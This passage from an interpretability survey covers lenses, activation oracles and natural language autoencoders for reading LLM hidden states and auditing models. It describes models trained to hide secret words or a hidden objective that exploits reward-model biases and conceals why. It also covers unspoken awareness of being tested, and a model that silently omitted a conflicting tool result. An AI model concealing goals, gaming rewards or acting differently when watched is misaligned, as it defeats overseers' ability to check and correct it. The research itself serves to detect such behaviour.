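All these lenses can show only concepts that the vocabulary expresses in one token. For "blackmail", the J-lens shows "black", and the reader has to guess the rest. The limit depends on the vocabulary. Qwen's includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as 什么意思 ("what does this mean"), which appears when the model reads ambiguous text. Qwen normally recognises "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but when Nanda's team steered it away from such tokens, it praised the egg's nutritional value.

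Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens for longer words. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes short passages that end just before the word would appear. The word's direction is

(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_word − μ)

where μ_word is the average hidden state at the end of its passages, μ is the average over all words, and the first factor whitens the result, much as in an activation atlas. This lens reads "blackmail" as a whole. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" also changed the answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. But because the method learns from what comes next, it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer as the tuned lens does.

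Its vocabulary also has to be fixed in advance. The oracle lens removes this restriction by training a model to propose phrases whose template directions add up to roughly the original hidden state. This makes it similar to the natural language autoencoders described in the next section.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, a method that avoids training extra models. It takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens and has the language model complete them, given the original prompt, so that "black" might become "black hole". It then prompts the model to remember each candidate while reading an unrelated sentence about Paris. The method derives a direction for the candidate from the hidden states over that sentence and compares it with the original hidden state.

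Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 prompts that hint at a multi-token concept, using five models with 8 to 70 billion weights. The right concept reached the top ten in at least one middle layer for 36.6% of prompts with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Most failures occurred because the search for candidates missed the right concept. When they added it to the candidate list, it reached the top ten for 80–99% of prompts, depending on the model and lens.

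The search uses the prompt, so a sensible candidate could come from the text alone. Only the comparison with the hidden state connects it to what the model represents. That connection is useful for a pair of puzzles to which a model gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", although one puzzle contradicted itself. The Concept Lens returned "contradiction between the statements" for that puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one.

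## Reading a hidden state as sentences

A verbaliser's sentences can express relations that a lens's list of words cannot. For example, they can distinguish a question about a spider's legs from a story about eight spiders.

Researchers show a hidden state to a language model by inserting it in place of a token's embedding, since both are lists of numbers of the same length. For example, the prompt could be "What is X about?", with the embedding of X replaced by a hidden state from another text. The model then writes an answer as it would for any other prompt.

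Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried this in 2024 with models that had no extra training, and called the method Patchscopes. This is difficult because a hidden state from the middle of a network is unlike the embeddings the model normally receives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents LatentQA, which trains the verbaliser on such hidden states, as a remedy.

### Training a model to answer questions

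This training needs hidden states with known content. To get them, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, put an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, before a conversation and ask GPT to write questions and answers about the instruction. They then insert hidden states from the conversation into a copy of the model and fine-tune the copy to give those answers. If the hidden states come only from the user's message, the copy has to rely on information that attention carried over from the instruction.

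Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples of three kinds:

| Source | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|
| Conversations with planted instructions | Answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" |
| Seven classification datasets | Answer yes-or-no questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?" |
| Ordinary text and chats | Write up to 20 tokens that come just before or after the hidden states |

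They call the resulting models activation oracles. An oracle adds the hidden state v to its own hidden state h at a placeholder token in an early layer, after rescaling v to the same length as h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), v shrinks to (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9). The rescaling lets the same oracle read hidden states of any size, including the difference between two hidden states.

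Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to hide something. Twenty "Taboo" versions of Gemma 2 9B each give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. For versions of Llama 3.3 70B that secretly follow an encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The Taboo word is not in the prompt, so the oracle can't have found it just by recovering the prompt's text. However, on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that doesn't use hidden states did better. It has the model complete a user's message beginning with words like "The secret is".

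Other audits gave weaker results. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, then gave an auditing agent the oracle's description of how the hidden states had changed. The agent scored about 2 out of 5, which means it identified the subject of the advice but not that anything was wrong with it. An existing method scored about the same. In another test, the researchers taught models facts about 100 fictional people and gave them prompts containing only a name. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions about that person correctly, compared with 5% for models without oracle training.

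Oracles also tend to guess when they can't determine the answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) suggests that LatentQA's questions may encourage this, because the hidden states often don't contain the answer in an accessible form. The paper's method instead splits a model's written reasoning in two and asks the oracle about the second part, using hidden states from the first. This produced more specific answers.

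### How a natural language autoencoder works

An oracle's user has to think of the right question, and the question may suggest an answer. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The verbaliser turns a hidden state into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into a hidden state. A description counts as good if the reconstructed state is close to the original, so nobody has to supply the correct description.

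Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the hidden state in place of a special token, inside a fixed prompt that asks for four or five short snippets describing it. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the hidden state came from. It reads the description and produces a hidden state at its last token. Šekrst and Geld point out that this is the state of a model that has just read a description, so a learned linear map and a constant are used to convert it into an estimate of the original hidden state.

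Without further preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut pieces of text at random points and record the hidden state at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 then summarises each piece by listing what a language model would use to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the hidden states, and the reconstructor learns to produce the hidden states from the summaries.

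The second stage uses reinforcement learning and no longer needs the summaries. For each hidden state h, the verbaliser writes several descriptions. If ĥ is the reconstruction from one of them, its reward is

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Suppose four descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4, so training makes the first description more likely and the last less likely. The verbaliser has to learn by trial and error because words, unlike pixels, can't change by small amounts. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary gradient descent.

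Nothing in this reward requires the descriptions to be readable, and the two models could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Training therefore also penalises the verbaliser for moving away from the writing style it had after the warm start. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p ln(p/q)

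where p is the probability the verbaliser now gives to a possible next token, q is the probability it gave after the warm start, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If two tokens each had a probability of 0.5 and now have 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37. If nothing has changed, it is zero. The finished descriptions seem to carry their information in their ordinary meaning, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

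### Fraction of variance explained

The measure of reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average hidden state and E is the average over many hidden states, all rescaled to length 1. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

Suppose that half of the hidden states are (1, 0), from texts about rabbits, and half are (0, 1), from texts about mice. The average is (0.5, 0.5), and every hidden state has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) for rabbits and (0.6, 0.8) for mice, the squared error is 0.4 and the FVE is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. If it instead returns (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), the error falls to 0.08 and the FVE rises to 0.84.

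The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The FVE rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each gain of the same size takes several times as many steps as the last.

An FVE of 0.7 does not mean that the description contains 70% of the hidden state's meaning. A description could reach 0.8 while leaving out everything that the J-lens directions represent, which is important for multi-step reasoning but makes up little of the variance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also used five tests in which they knew some of the information the hidden state should contain. Scores on these tests improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose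 from 83% to 86%.

### Comparison with feature inversion

Feature inversion also turns a hidden state into something people can read, and is scored on how well the result reproduces the original numbers. The penalty on the verbaliser's style serves the same purpose as feature inversion's penalty on unnatural images. Both have the drawback of adding information that did not come from the hidden state. For the verbaliser, this is Claude's idea of what a language model might be thinking about.

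Feature inversion checks a match by running the candidate image through the network under study. An NLA's description doesn't have to produce the target hidden state when the original model reads it. Only the reconstructor, which has learned what the verbaliser's descriptions usually mean, has to recover that state. The description can therefore be about the hidden state, such as "the next line will probably end in 'rabbit'", rather than a replacement for the original text. But a good match then depends on a second trained network, as in the work of Dosovitskiy and Brox.

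A verbaliser could take a shortcut by copying out the original text. Its descriptions sometimes quote that text, but they are under 500 tokens long, so many of the training texts are too long to copy in full.

### Three cases and their independent checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the couplet in which dictionary entries had already revealed a planned rhyme. Its first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the NLA's description of the hidden state at the end of that line also mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then passed both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results gave them a direction to add to the original hidden state. When they added enough of it, the model ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

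This worked only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the hidden state outright with the reconstruction from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added direction may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number, but its system instructions said even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a direction that led to more odd answers than a random direction did. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, but the behaviour was fragile and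 did not seem to recur on the public version of the model.

In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language of the coming reply and hardly ever named other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language. They later found such examples. This is the most convincing of the three cases, because the researchers checked their explanation against the training data, without relying on hidden states.

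In the third case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the tool's different result. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before calling the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how dictionary features affect one another and the output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model processed the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers doubt that it had planned to deceive.

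### Measuring suspicion that a model doesn't express

Safety tests are less informative if the model detects that it is being tested. In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 sometimes declined to blackmail anyone and didn't mention a test, but the NLA's description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect the belief and checked whether the descriptions changed too.

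For each transcript, they read descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the transcript as aware if a grading model flagged any of them. They then made three comparisons:

- **Tests and real use.** Anthropic reports awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% of problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations on its website. Across 16 evaluations, the rate was above 5% in ten, and in seven of these the model never mentioned being tested.
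- **Steering.** Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the hidden states raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered it.
- **Realism.** Claude rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all of them, although several of the differences were within the noise.

Together, these results are good evidence that the measure responds to the model's suspicion. The percentages are much less informative, because they depend on reading 50 tokens per transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, partly because 50 random tokens easily miss a short remark in a long response.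 The grader also counts descriptions that name a benchmark's format, and recognising a familiar format is not quite the same as suspecting a test.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct check. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, without discussing this in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in nearly all answers to a standard multiple-choice test and in about 15% of answers to real users. The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from earlier hidden states using ten linear probes, 22 readouts from the J-lens, and activation oracles. None of these methods predicted it reliably, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues. The study did not test NLAs.

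### Finding a hidden motive

In the auditing benchmark, an AI agent investigates a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. This version was trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal the reason. The agent succeeds if it discovers that the model has learned about the biases and exploits them, not merely that it behaves oddly.

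Agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other tools such as sparse autoencoders. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The NLA's training texts did not include the fictional study, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the NLA from the model under investigation, so its weights already contained the relevant knowledge.

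The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. It also gave no benefit to agents that could search only the first-stage training data, because they quickly found the fictional study there. The results also depended on the layer, as the output of an NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. A success rate of 12–15% is a real improvement over 3%, but most audits still failed.

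### Reusing an NLA on a fine-tuned model

Training a new NLA for every version of a model would be expensive. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs for four open models still work after fine-tuning. For 20 Taboo versions of each model, the average change in FVE was:

| Original model | Prompts about the secret | Neutral prompts |
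|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.31 | −0.08 |

Light fine-tuning therefore did little harm except with the largest model, but heavy retraining made the original NLA unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on trillions more tokens of mostly code.

They also subtracted the original model's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbaliser describe the difference. For most Taboo versions, the descriptions revealed the secret word, often at tokens before the user's message. On the models trained to give bad advice, however, NLAs did worse than older methods. Auditors using NLAs scored an average of 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.18 for activation oracles and 3.55 for a method that needs no training. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. NLAs did worse than the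 older methods partly because their descriptions usually began with the style and format of a text and mentioned its subject only in passing.

For Qwen2.5-7B, further training on differences raised the share of descriptions that named the secret word from 9.2% to 35.8% on versions it had not trained on. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

### Choosing which positions to read

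A verbaliser writes up to about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every position in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4.7 million descriptions to find out which positions are worth reading. They used four datasets of prompt injections, lies and secret words, and had a language model judge whether each description was about the relevant threat.

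Researchers compared 13 signals from inside the model, such as its uncertainty about the next token, with a simple ranking based on a token's position and whether it belongs to the user's message, the reply or the markers between them. The ranking predicted relevant descriptions better than the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. The markers just before the reply and the end of the user's message were often good places to look, so an auditor can sometimes find a threat before the model has answered.

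Reading the top-ranked 5% of positions found at least one relevant description almost as often as reading them all. It succeeded 99.5% as often for one set of prompt injections and 95.8% as often for the secret words, compared with 76.1% and 59.4% for random positions. On the other set of injections, random positions did equally well because most descriptions were relevant. The ranking was least effective for lies, at 81.3%, probably because the evidence is spread over the whole conversation.

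The secret words were also used to test whether the verbaliser was simply guessing from the text. At positions where the text was identical for three fine-tuned versions of a model, the descriptions for each version named its own secret word 12–25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8%. For the other datasets, the judge checked only whether a description was about the threat, and a false description could pass that check as easily as a true one.

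## Whether a verbal description is true of the hidden state

A description can be about the right subject and still make false claims about it. The argument for trusting an NLA starts with its reconstructor, which sees only the description. If the reconstructor rebuilds the hidden state accurately, the description must contain information about that state. But accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the description's claims about the state are true. "The woman in the red coat who is waiting for her husband" can lead us to the right woman even if she is waiting for a taxi. Dingeto (2026) points out in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that the reconstruction score is nevertheless the main criterion users apply.

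### False claims beside correct answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions' claims about the input text, which can be checked directly. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model split each description into claims and judge whether each was true. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, report the accuracy as 64% for claims about themes, 28% for claims about named people or things, and 24% for details. For a passage on Korean history, one description got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage never mentions.

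Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The NLA's developers therefore read descriptions for themes and repeated claims. This is sensible, but neighbouring hidden states are similar and the same verbaliser describes them, so it could easily repeat a mistake from one description to the next.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured two things separately for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One judge, a language model, compared each claim with the source text and marked it as supported, contradicted or unsupported. Another judge saw only the description and used it to answer questions about the text, such as its topic, sentiment or tense, and to pick the real continuation out of ten:

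| Model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions answered correctly | Continuations picked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

Both results can hold because a judge can answer the questions without much of what the descriptions claim. For example, one source text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right to mention somebody's real name, but gave it as "Kristopher Ellis" and then "Tracy Ellzell". If a description contains one correct claim about the topic and four invented names, 80% of its claims are wrong, but a judge can still use it to answer every question about the topic.

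The figures in the first column also overstate how many claims are false. A claim that the next line will end in "rabbit" would presumably count as unsupported if the text doesn't contain the word, even if the model is planning that rhyme. This explanation doesn't apply to invented names.

More training does not seem to fix the problem of false claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Training should therefore favour true claims, but the rate of false ones stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported and contradicted claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

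### Starting from false descriptions

Before reinforcement learning, the verbaliser learns from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. Zhang and Turner altered these guesses to test how much they matter, using NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. In one version, every guess ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps, probably because it took up space without helping to distinguish one hidden state from another. It also removed nearly all of a subtler bias in favour of Carthage that Claude had written into the guesses.

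In another version, Claude had to make every statement false:

| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False guesses | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs end up almost equally good at reconstruction, but one makes about ten times as many plausible claims as the other, where "plausible" means accurate about the text. Reinforcement learning removed material that did not help reconstruction, but it did not remove falsehoods.

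One likely reason is that Claude still quoted the last word of the text correctly in almost all its false guesses. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each normal guess, which is about that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. A few correct words may therefore account for most of the FVE. The false claims may also be wrong in a consistent way that the reconstructor can learn to interpret.

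These NLAs are small and trained on relatively little text, and even the normal one is far less accurate than the NLA for Opus 4.6. But the Opus NLA has a lower FVE, 0.61, so the comparison also suggests that reconstruction is a poor guide to accuracy.

One remedy is to reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added 50 training steps in which a language model acted as a judge, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the hidden states. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The judge can check only claims about the text, so this reward can't correct claims about what the model is planning.

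### Information that reconstruction does not reward

Lek and colleagues also show that the ordinary reward can ignore useful information. Suppose a hidden state is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the reconstructor must guess a vector of length 1. For any description, the lowest possible average squared error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the hidden states that the description leaves open. With no description, μ is (0, 0) and the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but (1, 0) and (−1, 0) also average to (0, 0), so the error is still 2. A guess of (1, 0) would have an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half. By contrast, "right or up" also leaves two possibilities, but their average is (0.5, 0.5) and the error falls to 0.59. The two descriptions are equally informative, but only one earns a reward.

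Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the hidden state as well as the description:

x = ah + bε, where a² + b² = 1

Here h is the hidden state and ε is random noise. The reconstructor estimates which part of x is noise, and the verbaliser gets a higher reward if its description helps. Suppose h is (1, 0), a is 0.6, b is 0.8, and the noisy copy is (0.6, 0.6). This fits "right" and "up" equally well, so the best estimate without a description is about (0.25, 0.25), with a squared error of 0.62. The description "horizontal" rules out "up", so the best estimate becomes (0.51, 0) and the error falls to 0.24. Across all noise levels, the reward for "horizontal" is about ln 2 higher than for an uninformative description. Ln 2 is the information gained by ruling out half of the possibilities.

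Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLAs with ordinary NLAs that they had trained themselves:

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted, ordinary | Unsupported or contradicted, Flow-NLA | Questions correct, ordinary | Questions correct, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

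This is a real improvement with little downside, and the descriptions were also clearer. But most claims still lack support, and the theory doesn't explain why fewer should be false. The new reward covers more of the information in a description, but it still doesn't measure whether any sentence is true. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may reward unsupported wording, and that other differences between the training runs could account for part of the gap.

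### Whether the verbaliser only recovers the text

Even a true description may reveal nothing about the model. A verbaliser might use the hidden state only to work out what the input text was, then answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on six tasks from earlier evaluations, such as naming a country's currency. Their baseline was the same language model with the text and the question but no hidden states:

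| Model | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither method beat the baseline on average, so a good score on these tasks is no evidence that a verbaliser reads anything beyond the text. Li and colleagues then trained another model to rebuild the text from Llama's hidden states. When ordinary Llama answered from the rebuilt text, it again averaged 64%. The hidden states therefore contain enough of the text for a verbaliser to answer by recovering it, though this doesn't prove that verbalisers do so.

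To separate the two models' knowledge, they taught the model under study facts about fictional people. When each person's attributes fitted the stereotypes their name suggested, the LatentQA verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and the verbaliser's answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the model had learned. With invented people and invented attributes, both methods scored zero on every question.

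In the reverse test, the verbaliser had learned invented facts that the model under study had not. A faithful verbaliser should have failed, but this one was right 27% of the time on average, about as often as when both models had learned the facts (24%). Some of the correct answers could be guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. Still, the result is good evidence that these verbalisers fill gaps from their own knowledge.

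The best evidence that NLA descriptions do more than recover the text comes from the models trained to conceal a word. The descriptions named each version's own secret even where the text was identical. Torrielli and colleagues used NLAs for the original models, so neither the text nor the verbaliser's weights contained the secret. The difference between the descriptions must therefore come from the hidden states.

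This is compatible with the failures that Li and colleagues found. The secrets were "moon", "ship" and "snow", which are in every verbaliser's training data, while the invented attributes were not in the verbaliser's training data. Li and colleagues also did not test NLAs. A verbaliser can apparently report some things that only the model under study has learned, at least if the verbaliser has already learned words for them. But we can't infer that any particular sentence comes from the hidden state, especially if the verbaliser could have predicted it from the text.

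Bazzani and Mossing provide further evidence that NLA descriptions do more than recover the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own hidden states than with the text itself. Rebuilding the text could not produce this advantage. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the clues are in the text. Qwen's hidden states may already have encoded the inference in a form that the NLA could describe but Qwen could not report, or the NLA may have learned in training to make the inference itself.

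### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld raise a more basic objection, which would apply even if every claim about the text were true. They imagine a state described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of the description identifies the state, so the reconstructor may not need the second part, which explains what the state does.

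Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0), and the first part of the description alone gives a reconstruction of (0.8, 0.6), with a squared error of 0.4. Adding "deciding to soften bad news" changes the reconstruction to (0.96, 0.28). Adding "estimating the reader's social class" instead changes it to (0.96, −0.28). Both additions reduce the error to 0.08, and because the reward depends only on the reconstruction, they get the same reward even though at most one of them explains the state correctly.

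The experiment that deleted single claims doesn't settle this, because all the deleted claims were about the input text. Šekrst and Geld also point out that false claims related to the text were more useful to the reconstructor than unrelated false ones. We would expect this if a claim's usefulness depends on how close it is to the right subject, and true claims are useful mainly because they are closest.

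Steering is a better reply, because it tests a description against the model's behaviour. The experiment that changed "reward" to "penalty" led Opus 4.6 to give more odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about which answers would be rewarded. Šekrst and Geld accept only that the state affects the choice, since altering it may have had the same effect as telling the model in a prompt that even numbers are penalised.

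The experiment supports only the weaker reading, but further experiments could help distinguish it from the stronger one. Researchers could, for example, make the same change and then ask the model to advise somebody else on which answers earn a reward. The advice should change if the model has a belief about the reward, but not if it merely tends to write odd numbers.

There is little sign so far that descriptions of hidden states help people predict how a model would behave in a different situation, as they should if they explained what the states do. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. In Bazzani and Mossing's own test, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions in which a mark indicated the right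 option every time except the last, when it indicated a wrong one. A judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the mark had caused the model's mistake. Performance on this task stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

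Šekrst and Geld propose reporting a description's claims about the text separately from its claims about the model's thinking, and treating every explanation as a hypothesis until an intervention supports it. If rewording an explanation doesn't change the reconstruction, the reconstruction score doesn't support the explanation. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld would also publish the error rate for claims about the text as a minimum for the rate among claims about the model's thinking. This seems a reasonable default, though the second rate could be lower.

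Their most worrying point is that independent checks are hardest to find for the behaviour that auditors most want to catch, such as deception or a hidden goal. Existing checks for whether a model suspects it is being tested show that some hidden state differs between tests and real use, but that state could represent artificial prompts or a benchmark's format rather than a belief that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), likewise judges that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's visible reasoning.

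### Whether an oracle's stated confidence means anything

Since activation oracles tend to guess, it would help to know when to trust them. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested several ways to get such a score from four oracles, using models that each conceal one of 20 words. These are the ranges across the four oracles:

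| Source of the confidence score | Correct answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| The probability it gives to the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Its probabilities for a list of the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The AUC here measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The confidence an oracle writes down is useless by this measure. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher confidence on average when it was wrong. In one case, an oracle wrote 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement among its samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

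The oracles did much better with a list because most of their wrong free-text answers were not among the 20 words. They wrote generic words such as "secret" or "password", which often came from the question. When restricted to the list, they chose the right word in a third to a half of those cases, so they had more information about the secret than their written answers showed.

An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list, so agreement among samples is probably the best option. At the default setting, agreement differed from actual accuracy by an average of 6 to 18 percentage points, compared with 56 to 78 for the written number. Agreement can show that an oracle isn't guessing at random, but it can't expose an error that the oracle makes every time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that simple rewordings of the question shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10%,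 so it is worth rewording the question as well as repeating it.
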